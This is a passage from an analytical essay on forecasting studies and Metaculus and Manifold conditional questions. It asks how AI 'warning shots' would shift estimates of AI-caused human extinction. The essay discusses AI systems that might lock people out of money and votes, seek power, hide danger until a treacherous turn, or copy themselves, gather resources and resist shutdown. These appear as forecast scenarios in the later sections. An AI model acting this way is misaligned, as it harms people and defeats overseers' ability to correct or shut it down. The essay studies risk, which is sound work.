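| Relative risk | 13.4 | 100 | about 1 |
| POM | 3.55% | 25% | about 0.5% |

Of the other seven, three would not have changed their estimates and one would have lowered theirs. The remaining three would have raised theirs, but by a factor that can't average much above 1.5, because the group's average is 13.4. The median multiple for all eight is therefore at most about 1.3. If the scores for the other questions stayed the same, a POM of 0.5 percent would drop CX30 from first to fifth among the superforecasters' questions for 2030.

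Averaging all eight forecasters' estimates instead of their multiples would give a different headline figure. The one forecaster's rise of 9.9 percentage points adds about 1.2 points to the group's average of 0.25 percent. If the other seven forecasters' changes roughly cancelled out, the average would rise to about 1.5 percent, a sixfold increase, compared with the average multiple of thirteen.

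McCaslin and colleagues knew about the problem but used ordinary averages because, they argue, an apparent outlier in a very small group may represent a real minority in a larger population. One person in eight could represent an eighth of all skeptical superforecasters, and a median would leave out their view. This is a fair argument, because a group with a few people who would react very strongly to a warning shot is different from a group with none.

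But the faction argument assumes that the forecaster holds the view steadily, and the evidence for that is poor. In the one-minute screen two months earlier, the same person's answers on CX30 scored 1.8 percent of the maximum, compared with 25 percent in the longer survey, though the question's wording was the same. Even that smaller score accounts for nearly all of the group's 0.26 percent average in the screen, so none of the others seem to have found the question informative. This person's answers to a question about the feasibility of dangerous pathogens fell from 43 percent of the maximum in the screen to 1.2 percent in the longer survey, though the researchers had rewritten that question, which may explain some of the fall.

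The instability went beyond one person. Across all the 2030 questions, the scores from people's screening answers had almost no correlation (0.03) with their scores in the main survey. For example, a question on whether revenue from deep learning would double every two years scored zero on every superforecaster's screening answers, then came second in the main survey. Some of the difference may come from people spending 20 minutes on a question in the main survey instead of one minute in the screen. Either way, the ranking of near-term questions depends a lot on when people answer and how long they think.

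As another check, the researchers drew many artificial samples from the respondents and counted how often each question beat the others. CX30 won 83 percent of its comparisons among superforecasters, but this is consistent with an ordinary question that one person rated very highly. In the usual version of this method, which draws eight people with replacement from the original eight, any given person appears in about 66 percent of the samples. If CX30 won almost every comparison when that person was in the sample and about half of them otherwise, it would win about 83 percent overall.

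CX30 also had an outlier among the experts, but a much milder one. That expert gave the event a 5 percent chance and would have tripled their estimate of extinction risk if it happened. The other four, on average, gave it about a 45 percent chance and would have multiplied their estimates by 1.6. The experts' score therefore depends much less on one answer, although it still comes from five people.

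### The same effect in CX50

CX50 has the highest average score of any question the superforecasters rated, and McCaslin and colleagues say that it too benefits from a single strong opinion. They do not give that person's numbers, but seven people rated the question and their multiples averaged 23.2. If the other six had not changed their estimates, that person would have had to multiply an estimate by about 156. In that case, the ceiling rule implies that they gave the event less than one chance in 150.

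In the resampling, CX50 won 67 percent of its comparisons, and each of the seven forecasters would appear in 66 percent of samples. The question seems to have won when this forecaster was in the sample and lost almost every time otherwise.

CX50's rank depended on which average was used. The screen ranked questions by the superforecasters' median score, which one strong opinion cannot raise, and CX50 failed it. The researchers added it to the later survey anyway and ranked questions there by the mean, which put CX50 first. Its mean score was similar in the screen (6.82 percent) and the later survey (6.34 percent), and a single respondent was responsible for the high mean both times.

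That makes the faction argument more convincing for CX50 than for CX30. The strong opinion on CX50 seems to have been stable over time, and it is understandable. A person who finds it nearly unthinkable that AI could kill a million people by accident might conclude, if it did, that their whole picture of the technology was wrong. It is harder to explain why the other six apparently would have learned very little from the same disaster. Perhaps they had already allowed for such disasters in their small estimates of extinction, or perhaps they thought that even a million deaths would be little evidence about whether AI could kill everyone.

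ZA50 is the better-supported incident question for the superforecasters. It won 87 percent of its resampled comparisons, the most of any question, and the researchers do not attribute its score to one respondent. On average, the superforecasters would have multiplied their estimates by 2.4 if developers had to shut down a power-seeking system.

Even that figure probably overstates the typical reaction. Across all the interview questions due by 2030, including those not about incidents, the superforecasters' multiples averaged 3.6, but the middle half lay between 1 and 1.5. For the later questions, the average was 4.6 and the middle half was the same. The experts' multiples for the 2030 questions averaged 1.2, with the middle half between 1 and 1.2. So forecasters in both groups would typically leave their estimates alone or raise them slightly. The superforecasters' averages are large because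 a few people would react very strongly to a few events.

### Why would the estimate go up?

An AI incident should raise estimates of extinction risk if it shows that AI is more dangerous than people thought, and lower them if it frightens governments and companies into acting.

McCaslin and colleagues posted a summary of the study on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2024. In the study's diagram of the experts' answers, extinction was more than twice as likely if CX30 happened as if it did not. A reader, Will Aldred, asked why the experts were so sure that the first effect would outweigh the second, which he thought was far from obvious. He added that the most dangerous systems would probably be good at avoiding warning shots, an argument known as the treacherous turn. If so, a visible incident would be weaker evidence of danger than it seems.

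Avital Morris, one of the study's authors, offered three possible reasons for the result. Only a handful of experts had rated each question, so she was wary of reading much into any one number. Experts might also think that an administrative lockout would not provoke a useful reaction, or that it would be unusually hard to recover from. She contrasted the result with the adversarial collaboration, whose concerned participants overlapped substantially with these experts. On its question about escalating warning shots, which involved many deaths or great damage, the concerned group would have lowered its estimate, mostly for the reasons Aldred gave.

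Two small, overlapping groups gave opposite answers about two different incidents. That suggests the kind of incident matters, but only five people rated CX30, so the difference could also be chance. Morris hoped the public versions of the questions would bring in more answers.

CX50 requires the world's response to the disaster to fail, so its relative risk of 23.2 applies to a warning shot that led to little useful action. Someone who expected a million deaths to bring about strict controls on AI could not express that in their answer. Several interviewees had imagined their disasters in the same way, with little political interest or no good ideas about what to do.

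One interviewee described a warning shot that helps, in which a major AI disaster leads to strong coordination on AI alignment between the United States, China and others, under people who understand the risk. The question writers left out the disaster and asked whether an international organization with both countries as members and a budget of at least $20 million would exist by 2050. The question did not pass the screening, and neither group answered it in the longer survey. The study therefore has no rating for a disaster followed by a good response.

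### Sixteen possible futures

Rating events one at a time doesn't show whether several together would add up to a much larger change. To find out, the researchers went back to the superforecasters, mostly in February and March 2024, and seven answered. These seven considered four events together: CX30, ZA50, CX50 and CQ30, a question about extinction-level pathogens.

CQ30 comes true if, by 2030, at least 60 percent of a panel of virologists and synthetic biologists agree that people could probably create a pathogen capable of threatening human extinction within 70 years, and at least 30 percent think that doing so would probably cost less than $5 million. It is not an incident, since it can come true without anyone being harmed. It was the question that the superforecasters most agreed was informative, although none of them rated it above 5.2 percent of the maximum.

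Each forecaster assigned probabilities to the sixteen possible combinations of four yes-or-no events and estimated the chance of extinction under each. The researchers then averaged the answers. The average estimate of the chance of extinction before any of the events was 0.94 percent, up from 0.25 percent in the main survey, partly because two people had raised their estimates since.

| What happens | Multiple of the baseline | Estimate of extinction by 2100 |
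|---|---|---|
| None of the four events | 0.3 | about 0.3% |
| Baseline | 1 | 0.94% |
| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible and CX50 occurs | 6.6 | 6.21% |
| All four events | 10.7 | about 10% |

The third row covers all futures in which those two events happen, whether or not the others do. The superforecasters gave such futures a 2.82 percent chance. Multiplying that by 6.21 percent gives 0.175 percent, so almost a fifth of the group's total risk comes from futures it considers less than 3 percent likely. The bottom row describes a world in which AI has locked people out of ordinary life, developers have had to shut down a power-seeking system, a million people have died without an adequate response, and experts think a cheap extinction-level pathogen is coming. The skeptics' average estimate in that world is about 10 percent, still below the 16.8 percent that the concerned experts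 gave with no incident.

The estimate falls to 0.3 if none of the four events happens. Because the estimates across all futures have to average out to the baseline, futures with none of the events can hold at most about a third of the total risk. These skeptics therefore place most of the risk in futures with at least one of the warnings. But the four deadlines run to 2050, so decades would have to pass before anyone could make the full reduction.

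CX50 alone multiplied the superforecasters' estimates by 23.2 and CX30 alone by 13.4, yet the two combined with two more bad events multiplied the estimate by an oddly low 10.7. The main reason is probably how the researchers averaged. For single events, they averaged each person's multiple, but for combinations they averaged the probabilities first and then took a ratio.

Averaging forecasters' multiples can give a very different result from averaging their probabilities first. If one forecaster would go from 0.1 percent to 10 percent after an incident and another would stay at 1 percent, their multiples are 100 and 1, which average 50.5. But their average estimate rises from 0.55 to 5.5 percent, a multiple of ten. Averaging the probabilities first gives more weight to people with high estimates and less to a large multiple from a tiny base.

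One of the seven superforecasters also dominates the average in the combinations survey. Their estimate had risen from 1 percent to 4.2 percent by the time of this survey, and it accounts for 0.6 points of the 0.94 percent baseline. The survey's results therefore depend less on the person with the hundredfold update and more on the least skeptical person in the group.

The researchers chose two of the survey's four events, CX30 and CX50, for their high average POM, which came from a single outlier in each case. The experts did not take part because the researchers judged the task too laborious for them, so nobody has asked concerned people how several incidents would add up.

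### Were the questions nine times better?

The study's main claim is about its method, not warning shots. McCaslin and colleagues report that, among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions with similar deadlines on forecasting platforms (p = .025).

All the ratings in this comparison came from the skeptical superforecasters, seven or eight per question. The experts rated only two of the platform questions. One was whether a machine would match human experts in a broad test before 2040, and the experts found it more informative than any of the three incidents they rated. Its POM was 4.19 percent for the experts and 0.14 percent for the superforecasters. A comparison based on the experts' answers might have given quite different results.

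The researchers chose the ten platform questions mainly by how many people had taken part in them on Metaculus and the prediction market site Manifold. A question's popularity has little to do with how informative it is about extinction. One question was whether an AI could generate a full-length film from a prompt by 2028, and another was whether a language model would beat a top chess player. Both scored 0.00 percent. The platforms were not trying to find questions that bear on human extinction, and McCaslin and colleagues say it should not be surprising if people who were trying did better.

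None of the ten platform questions describes AI doing harm, though such questions existed. One asked whether an AI malfunction would kill at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion of damage before 2032, and a researcher judged that it completely captured one interviewee's idea. But it was not popular enough to be among the ten, and the superforecasters did not rate it. The comparison is therefore between questions partly about harm and questions mostly about capabilities, rated by a group that tends to find harm more informative. Some of the gap could come from the choice of topic, which a platform could copy without interviews.

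The interview questions had also been screened, and most were among the best of 75 as judged by the same superforecasters or by the experts' stand-ins. The two that the researchers drew at random from the bottom half scored 0.02 and 0.26 percent, both below the best platform questions, which scored 0.28 and 0.27 percent. Two questions are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that the interviews produced some good questions and many ordinary ones.

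Outliers affect this comparison too. The seven interview questions for 2030 averaged about 1.2 percent of the maximum, and the platform questions about 0.1 percent. Without the one forecaster, CX30 scored 0.5 percent, which would lower the interview questions' average to about 0.8 percent, about six times that of the platform questions. For the questions due after 2030, the interview questions had an elevenfold advantage that was not statistically significant (p = .10). CX50 supplies two thirds of the interview questions' total score in that group, and without it the advantage falls to between four and five times.

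So the advantage remains, but it is smaller. Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten platform questions, regardless of how far ahead CX30 and CX50 were. The statistical support is weaker than a single p-value suggests, because the researchers ran one test for each period and only one of the two passed the usual threshold. The standard correction for two tests lowers that threshold to .025, which is exactly the p-value of the test that passed.

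No two individual questions differed significantly. After correction for multiple comparisons, every p-value for the superforecasters was 1. The lowest for the experts was .638, for the gap between their highest-scoring and lowest-scoring later questions (14.7 percent against 0.25 percent). One set of questions can outperform another even when no single question reliably beats another, but we cannot tell from the study whether CX30 is more informative than ZD30, or whether any incident question is more informative than a question about deep-learning revenue. McCaslin and colleagues present the ratings as a demonstration of the method and advise readers not to place undue weight on them.

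### How well did the stand-ins predict the experts?

The five colleagues who stood in for the experts during the screen had spent a lot of time with them, and the researchers expected them to know how the experts thought. But for the questions due by 2030, their ratings had a strong negative correlation with the experts' own POM scores, so the questions they rated highly tended to be the ones the experts found uninformative.

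The stand-ins' top choice for 2030, a question about deep-learning revenue, ranked fourth of seven with the experts. The experts' second choice was EX30, about AI systems that buy goods and services on their own, which the researchers had included only as a random pick from the bottom half. The stand-ins did better on the later questions, where their ranking correlated with the experts' scores at about 0.4 in the right direction. But their top choice for 2050, about AI systems doing the work of top executives, ranked fifth of six with the experts.

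These comparisons involve very few questions and experts, so the negative correlation may be partly luck. But a screen that doesn't predict the final ratings is close to a random draw, and the researchers accept that many of the discarded questions might have scored better with these experts than the ones they saw. The experts ranked CX30 first among seven questions due by 2030, two of which were included by chance or for their popularity, but it might not have come first among all the questions with that deadline.

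The screen removed the questions about warning shots of a more ordinary size, which interviewees had proposed and the question writers had given specific thresholds. One question, titled "Warning shots", was about an AI-caused event that kills at least 200 people or does at least $2 billion of damage by 2040, followed at least two years later by another. A second was about a large company whose AI systems kill at least 1,000 people or cause $10 billion of damage, and then do something similar within five years. A third was about 10,000 deaths within a single year before 2070. The superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and the experts never saw them. Among the questions in the longer surveys that measured an incident by lives or money lost, none fell between the $10,000 of damage in ZD30 and the million deaths in CX50.

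## What do conditional question pairs on Metaculus add?

When their report came out in August 2024, McCaslin and colleagues opened some of its questions to the public on Metaculus and on Manifold, a play-money prediction market. So far, the public versions have drawn few of the extra answers Avital Morris hoped for. The most popular question in the Metaculus series had 76 forecasters in October 2025, and the fullest set of conditional forecasts comes from two traders on Manifold.

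### How a pair works

Metaculus introduced conditional pairs in February 2023. A pair joins two yes-or-no questions, a "parent" (the condition) and a "child" (the outcome). The forecaster gives two probabilities for the child, one if the parent resolves yes and one if it resolves no.

Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) uses an example about Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and Google's owner, Alphabet. The parent question, which sets the condition, was whether Bing would reach 5 percent of the search market by March 2024. The child question was whether Alphabet's market value would be below $1 trillion by 2025. The Metaculus community put the chance of that at 56 percent if Bing reached 5 percent and 44 percent if it did not.

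The twelve-point gap is larger than the update that news of either outcome should cause. Before the outcome is known, a forecaster's estimate should lie between the two figures, depending on how likely Bing is to succeed. If that chance were 25 percent (an invented figure), the current estimate for Alphabet would be 47 percent. News of Bing's success would then raise it by nine points, and news of its failure would lower it by three.

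The same arithmetic provides a consistency check. The forecast on a separate question about Alphabet's value should fall between 44 and 56 percent, and its exact position implies a probability for the Bing question. A forecast of 40 percent would be inconsistent with the pair. Such a mismatch is harder to interpret on a public platform than in a survey, where one person gives all the answers, because the parent, the child and the pair each have their own page on Metaculus and different people may have answered each one.

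Metaculus scores only the branch that matches the parent question's outcome and annuls the other. If Bing falls short and Alphabet's value drops anyway, Metaculus scores each forecaster's "if no" answer like a forecast on an ordinary question that resolved yes, and doesn't score the "if yes" answer.

Metaculus staff suggest pairing questions where one event leads to the other, as well as questions where a single factor drives both, so a conditional pair doesn't show whether the condition causes the outcome or is only evidence about it.

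### The 2024 series

McCaslin and colleagues posted the extinction question on Metaculus along with four indicator questions and four conditional pairs, each linking extinction to one indicator. The indicators were the four questions the skeptical superforecasters had found most informative. Manifold's page for the matching market attributes the choice to AI experts, but the series omits the two questions the experts rated highest and includes one they were never asked about.

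A user named lbiii posted the extinction question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?*. On 29 October 2025 it stood at 2 percent. The latest available forecasts for the indicators are from different dates:

- *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* (the lockout from money, votes, jobs or homes): 7.9 percent, from 16 forecasters, on 22 January 2025.
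- *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down due to exhibiting power-seeking behavior?*: 70 percent, from 12 forecasters, on 8 October 2024.
- *Between 2023 and 2030, will revenue from deep learning double every two years?*: 40 percent, from 29 forecasters, in September 2025.
- *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (a question on whether governments would then do too little): 80 percent, from 34 forecasters, on 29 October 2025.

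Only three of the four indicators concern incidents, since the fourth is about revenue. Saved copies of the Metaculus pages have figures for these five questions but none for the four pairs.

The 2 percent estimate for extinction is about eight times the superforecasters' average in the study and about an eighth of the experts'. Few people seem to hold this middle view. On 22 January 2025, when 44 people had answered, the median on Metaculus was 1 percent and the mean was 19.1 percent, higher than the experts' average. If half the forecasters were at or below 1 percent, the other half must have averaged about 37 percent. The crowd appears to contain the same two camps as the studies, with the median falling between them.

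Another Metaculus question, posted by jzima (2017), is about human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and it stood at 1 percent in November 2025. The forecast on the AI question is higher, even though it covers only one cause. Both figures could be right, because a collapse that left 3,000 survivors would count for the AI question but not as extinction. However, at least half of the collapses counted by the AI question would have to leave somebody alive. The gap probably arose because the two questions drew different forecasters.

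### A change in the wording

The study's most severe incident question (CX50) required both a million deaths and a weak response, and the superforecasters gave the combination a 6 percent chance. The Metaculus question takes the million deaths as given, so its 80 percent is a forecast only about the response and cannot be compared with the 6 percent.

But it is a forecast on the point Will Aldred raised about the study, whether a warning shot would frighten governments into acting. The study's test of an adequate response is cutting the risk of a repeat by 10 percent. That is a low bar after a million deaths, and most forecasters still expected governments to miss it. The forecast has been fairly steady for such a small group. It was 75 percent on 22 December 2024, 69 percent six days later and 80 percent the following autumn. Forecasters may be so pessimistic partly because a world that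 has already let AI kill a million people is probably not good at controlling AI.

Under the new wording, both branches of the pair describe futures after a disaster, one with a weak response and one with an adequate response. Most futures, in which AI never kills a million people, belong to neither branch, so the overall extinction forecast no longer has to lie between the two conditional forecasts. Comparing the branches can still show how much forecasters think the response matters, which the study could not do.

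### What the forecasts imply

Manifold's matching market, *Conditional on the following events*, does have conditional values. It had two traders on 9 May 2026, 21 months after the launch.

| Condition | Chance of extinction if it happens | Chance if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Lockout by 2030 | 34% | 8% |
| Power-seeking system shut down by 2050 | 45% | 13% |
| Deep-learning revenue keeps doubling | 13% | 5% |
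| Weak response after an AI catastrophe | 66% | 4% (adequate response) |

A forecaster's current estimate of the chance of extinction must lie between the two branches of each of the first three pairs. The lockout branches allow anything from 8 to 34 percent, the shutdown branches 13 to 45, and the revenue branches 5 to 13, so only 13 percent fits all three. But an estimate of 13 percent would require certainty that no power-seeking system will be shut down by 2050 and that revenue will keep doubling. Traders on separate Manifold markets gave the shutdown a 66 percent chance in May 2025 and the revenue growth a 25 percent chance in April 2025.

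Combining each pair with the separate market for its condition gives three different estimates of extinction. The lockout had a 34 percent chance on Manifold in December 2025, so its pair implies a 17 percent chance of extinction. The shutdown pair implies 34 percent and the revenue pair 7 percent. Each of the separate markets had between three and eight traders, so these estimates are a few people's guesses, which nobody has reconciled.

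Dividing each "if it happens" price by the matching implied estimate gives a multiple that can be compared with those from the study. No values are available for Metaculus' pairs, but the ceiling rule also limits how large a multiple its forecasters could coherently give.

| Condition | Superforecasters | Experts | Manifold traders | Highest coherent multiple on Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockout by 2030 | 13.4 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 12.7 |
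| Power-seeking system shut down by 2050 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Deep-learning revenue keeps doubling | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

The Manifold multiples look more like the experts' than the superforecasters', at least for the two incidents. This may well be a coincidence, since there were two traders, and the superforecasters' 13.4 comes mostly from one person.

The Metaculus ceilings are based on forecasts from somewhat more people. Forecasters there thought a shutdown was so likely that it could raise an estimate of 2 percent only to about 2.9 percent. Their estimates already mostly reflected it, as the experts' did. They thought the lockout was unlikely, so in principle it could raise the same estimate to about 25 percent. The ceilings are approximate because the rule applies to individuals, and these are medians from groups that may barely overlap.

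All three conditions raise the estimate on Manifold, but the fourth pair shows how an incident could lower it. The traders gave extinction a 4 percent chance after a catastrophe with an adequate response, lower than any of the three estimates their other prices imply for today. If the response was weak, they gave it 66 percent. Weighting these by Metaculus' 80 percent for a weak response gives about 54 percent after a catastrophe, before the response is known. On these numbers, a catastrophe greatly raises the estimate on average and lowers it only if governments respond adequately, which has a 20 percent chance. The 54 percent figure combines two platforms and relies heavily on two traders, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact number.

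### Are there other pairs about AI incidents?

Outside this series, Metaculus seems to have no pair that links an AI incident to an AI catastrophe. The closest questions have a forecast for what happens if the condition is met, but none for what happens if it isn't.

The oldest relevant conditional question is part of Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) and is about whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will cut the human population by 95 percent or more. At the end of 2024 the forecast was 45 percent from 241 people, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 13 to 86 percent. By 20 June 2026 the forecast had fallen to 30 percent, with 329 people answering. This is close to the ratios of extinction to catastrophe in the 2022 tournament (18 percent for superforecasters and 25 percent for AI experts), although losing 95 percent of humanity is much milder than the tournament's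 definition of extinction, a population below 5,000.

Such questions can be chained. Metaculus lists a question on whether the population will fall by at least a tenth within any five years before 2100, at 35 percent, alongside jzima's extinction question. It lists another on whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will come from an AI failure, at 27 percent, alongside lbiii's. Multiplying these by the 30 percent gives a chance of about 2.8 percent that AI will kill at least 95 percent of humanity, close to the 2 percent for the population falling below 5,000. Like the tournament's ratios, the chain does not measure how people would react to a warning shot.

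A second question, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024), is conditional on AGI arriving. Its 142 forecasters put the chance of extinction at 2 percent in October 2025.

For more ordinary incidents, the Metaculus question with the most forecasters is whether an AI malfunction will cause 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage before 2032. In January 2025, 135 forecasters gave it a 75 percent chance. No conditional pair links this question to extinction, and the ceiling rule suggests that such a pair would not have shown much of an increase, because an event that likely can raise an estimate by at most a third, for example from 2 percent to about 2.7 percent.

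### Why would anyone answer carefully?

All four pairs have the same child question, on extinction. It closes in 2100, so few of the adults answering it will live to see their scores.

Forecasters also have an incentive to answer dishonestly. If humanity survives, the log score rewards low estimates of extinction. Someone who believes the chance is 20 percent would improve their score from −0.097 to −0.004 (in base-10 logarithms) by reporting 1 percent instead. If humanity does not survive, the lower answer scores much worse, but few people, if any, would be alive to see it. A forecaster who cares only about points should therefore enter the lowest number the site allows. In a conditional pair, they would enter that number in both branches, which would look like a belief that the incident does not affect the risk.

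Nobody knows how many people do this, but some clearly don't, because otherwise the mean on the extinction question could not have been as high as 19 percent.

Manifold has a version of the same problem. Traders who bet on extinction can never collect, and those who bet against it have to leave their stake in the market until 2100. In a comment on a market that pays out only if AI kills more than a billion people, one user pointed out that very few people expect Manifold to exist in such a world, and suggested a question about a dramatic disaster with 100 deaths instead. This problem should push extinction prices towards zero, so a price of 66 percent mostly indicates that few people have traded.

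Pairs about warning shots also give forecasters little reward for thinking hard, because the less likely the incident, the less likely the forecast of what would follow is ever scored. If the lockout has a 7.9 percent chance, Metaculus will annul the "if yes" branch, the one people most want to read, in about 92 of every 100 futures. An honest forecast still has the best expected score, because the branch counts in the other eight.

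Metaculus forecasters also choose themselves, since anyone can open an account and answer, whereas the institute recruited people with known records or expertise. With so few answers, one or two newcomers can move the result. The forecast on deep-learning revenue shifted by 21 points in one week in September 2025. If a pair made a similar jump after a real AI accident, the cause might be the accident or two new users.

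Nothing prompts people to return to their forecasts, either. After relevant news, a careful forecaster would have to update their forecasts for the extinction question, the indicator and both branches of every pair, and the reward would be the same score, far in the future.

### The case for the format

A conditional pair makes forecasters state how they think two events are connected, which separate questions about each event don't reveal. Metaculus' staff point out that two people can agree on the chance of the parent and the chance of the child while having very different ideas of that connection. Two forecasters might both give the lockout 8 percent and extinction 2 percent, but one thinks the lockout could lead to catastrophe and the other thinks it would only be a banking scandal.

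Metaculus pairs are also public and take less work than the study, which needed a long round of interviews and surveys. Anyone can add an answer or change an old one, and the site keeps a dated record of the community's forecast, so a researcher can compare it before and after an incident.

Conditional pairs work better when their questions resolve soon. For its *Conditional Cup* (2023), Metaculus planned about 60 pairs over 14 months, one a week. A pair about warning shots could also use a shorter horizon, keeping the incident as the parent question and choosing a child question that resolves sooner, such as whether governments pass a particular law within two years. Forecasters would see the result, and it would test one of the main assumptions behind the disagreement over whether warning shots help, though it would not measure extinction risk directly.

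The existing pairs will also allow one test this century. The lockout question has a 2030 deadline, and once it resolves, Metaculus will annul one branch of its pair. The remaining branch will then be equivalent to the plain extinction question, so the two forecasts should agree. If the plain forecast has not moved to the branch's earlier value, the forecasters have either learned something else in the meantime or not updated as their conditional forecast implied.

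## Why would no single incident close the gap between the two camps?

The skeptics and concerned participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration spent eight weeks looking for events by 2030 that would bring their estimates of existential catastrophe closer together. The best candidate they found was evaluators concluding that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, the researchers expected that learning whether this had happened would narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

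### How an answer can narrow or widen a disagreement

Value of information describes one forecaster. To describe two, Rosenberg and colleagues use value of discrimination, or VOD. They start with how far apart the two are today, which they measure by how much each would gain in log score by switching to the other's estimate if the other were right. For estimates a and b, the distance is

J(a, b) = D(a ‖ b) + D(b ‖ a) = (a − b) × log[a(1 − b) / (b(1 − a))]

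They then work out the same distance for the case in which C happens and the case in which it does not, and subtract the weighted average from today's distance:

VOD = J today − [w × J if C happens + (1 − w) × J if it does not]

The weight w combines the two forecasters' probabilities for C by taking the geometric mean of their odds. C is a "convergent crux" if VOD is positive, meaning the pair should disagree less once they know the answer, and a "divergent crux" if VOD is negative, meaning they should disagree more.

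In the researchers' example, one forecaster puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1 percent and another puts it at 40 percent. Both would say 90 percent if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1 percent if it did not. But the first gives that growth a 1 percent chance, and the second gives it 44 percent. The compromise probability is about 8 percent. In base-10 logarithms, the distance between their forecasts is 0.71 today, and it would be zero if the growth happened and 0.005 if it didn't. Learning whether the growth happened would therefore remove 99.3 percent of their disagreement.

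The example works because the two people agree on what the growth would mean but disagree on whether it will come. If they gave C the same probability, learning the answer could not, on average, narrow the gap between their estimates in percentage points, because each person's conditional estimates average out to their current one.

### The ARC Evals question

ARC Evals, now called METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), is an organization that tests whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. Participants forecast whether it, or a project with similar aims, would conclude by 31 December 2030 that state-of-the-art models have three abilities:

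- They can devise effective strategies for autonomous replication, meaning detailed plans that they could carry out to duplicate themselves without direct human help.
- They can effectively acquire the physical, digital or other resources they need to run and replicate.
- They can evade deactivation "in the wild", successfully resisting attempts to shut them down outside a controlled environment.

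Evaluators would have to show all three in real-world conditions or in tests that closely simulate them. They would apply their own standard of what counts as effective, and if several projects disagreed, a panel of experts would determine the majority view. The event is the discovery of a dangerous ability, which could happen without anyone being harmed.

| Group median | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
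| Chance that evaluators find the abilities | 25% | 1% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, starting estimate | 25% | 0.1% |
| Estimate if they find the abilities | 25% | 1% |
| Estimate if they do not | 22.8% | 0.1% |

The figures in the concerned column could not all come from one person, because someone whose estimate would stay at 25 percent after a yes must also stay there after a no. Each figure is a separate median, and the concerned participants disagreed about which way a yes should move their estimates. One would have added ten points because a yes would mean dangerous AI was coming sooner. Another would have become slightly less worried, since evaluators would have to be doing their work very well to catch such behavior by 2030. Others expected the finding to provoke a policy response, and two couldn't tell how the effects would balance.

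The answers also depended on how long people thought. In a ten-minute version with nearly the same wording, the concerned group's median probability for the finding was 40 percent instead of 25, and the skeptics' median estimate of catastrophe if the finding occurred was 0.25 percent instead of 1.

Rosenberg and colleagues paired every skeptic with every concerned participant, making 121 pairs. The ARC Evals question, in one of its two versions, was the best convergent crux for 49 of them. The runner-up, whether an AI would write and deploy better AI software without permission, was best for seven. For the in-depth version, the pair with the median share of disagreement removed was a skeptic and a concerned participant whom the researchers called Blake and Yael.

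| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Estimate of catastrophe today | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Estimate if they find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Estimate if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The compromise probability of 22.17 percent gives an average gap afterwards of about 21.7 points, but the published figure is 21.48. The researchers seem to have reduced the original 22.7 points by 5.35 percent, the share of disagreement removed on the logarithmic scale. The gap narrows by about one point on either calculation.

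Yael and Blake would move closer only if evaluators did not find the abilities. If evaluators did find them, Yael's estimate would rise by 7.6 points and Blake's by 0.02, widening the gap. The average gap narrows by one point under the compromise probability, but it stays at 22.7 points under Yael's own probability and falls to 20.9 under Blake's.

Learning whether evaluators make the finding would narrow the gap more for pairs who disagree more about how likely it is. A skeptic called Flint gave it a 1 percent chance and a concerned participant called Riley gave it 55 percent, and the answer would remove about 23 percent of their disagreement. Most of the narrowing would come from Riley, whose estimate of catastrophe would fall from 30 percent to about 24 percent if evaluators found nothing. Flint's estimate would hardly move either way, from 1.1 percent to 1.3 percent at most.

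### Why demonstrations matter to one side and their absence to the other

Much of the case for AI catastrophe rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would try to stay running and gather resources because both would help it reach that goal. Many skeptics accepted that this was possible, but said that nobody had shown it in practice and that thought experiments deserve little weight. Some added that deception and violence have drawbacks, so an AI would often have reasons to avoid them. If researchers found that models can replicate and resist shutdown, these skeptics would have the kind of evidence they accept. Only one of them said that these abilities were unlikely to be dangerous, and the median skeptic's estimate of catastrophe would rise tenfold.

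Participants also considered whether researchers would publish at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models developing instrumentally convergent goals. The median member of each group would not have changed their forecast based on the answer. One concerned participant thought such behavior was not very difficult to demonstrate, and a skeptic had already reviewed a paper claiming to show it. The skeptics in this study would apparently not accept laboratory examples in place of an ability that evaluators judged effective outside the laboratory.

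Concerned participants mostly expected the abilities to appear as AI improved, so several more years of rapid progress without them would lower their estimates. The absence of the abilities would barely change the median skeptic's estimate, because that person already thought it 99 percent likely.

### Testing the reasons for the small effect

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest several reasons why events by 2030 explain so little of the disagreement. One is that a starting estimate of 0.1 percent arithmetically limits how far an event can raise it. But that limit didn't determine the skeptics' answers here. With a 1 percent chance of the finding, they could have answered as high as 10 percent, and their median answer was 1 percent.

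The arithmetic also allows the concerned group to close most of the gap by lowering its estimate. A participant who put the risk of catastrophe at 25 percent and the chance of the finding at 25 percent could have answered 85 percent for a yes and 5 percent for a no. The absence of the abilities would then have removed four fifths of the distance to the skeptics. The concerned group's median after a no was 22.8 percent, so this group didn't see the next few years as decisive either.

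Perhaps 2030 is too early, with 70 years still to go. The one question with a later deadline, on "transformative" growth by 2070, supports this for the concerned group. It used the same 15 percent threshold for world GDP as the tournament's follow-up survey. The median concerned participant's score on it was 8.93 percent of the maximum, against 2.43 percent for the group's best question due by 2030. The experts in the conditional-tree study also expected to learn much more from later events.

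Waiting longer would not have brought the camps together. The growth question was one of the strongest divergent cruxes, and learning its answer would have increased the median pair's disagreement by about 5 percent. The concerned group's median probability for such growth was 43 percent, the skeptics' was 2 percent, and the two groups' ranges did not overlap. Participants also disagreed about whether such growth would show that people could control powerful AI or that the AI was powerful enough to be dangerous. Ten would have raised their estimates of catastrophe, eight would have lowered them and four would have left them unchanged.

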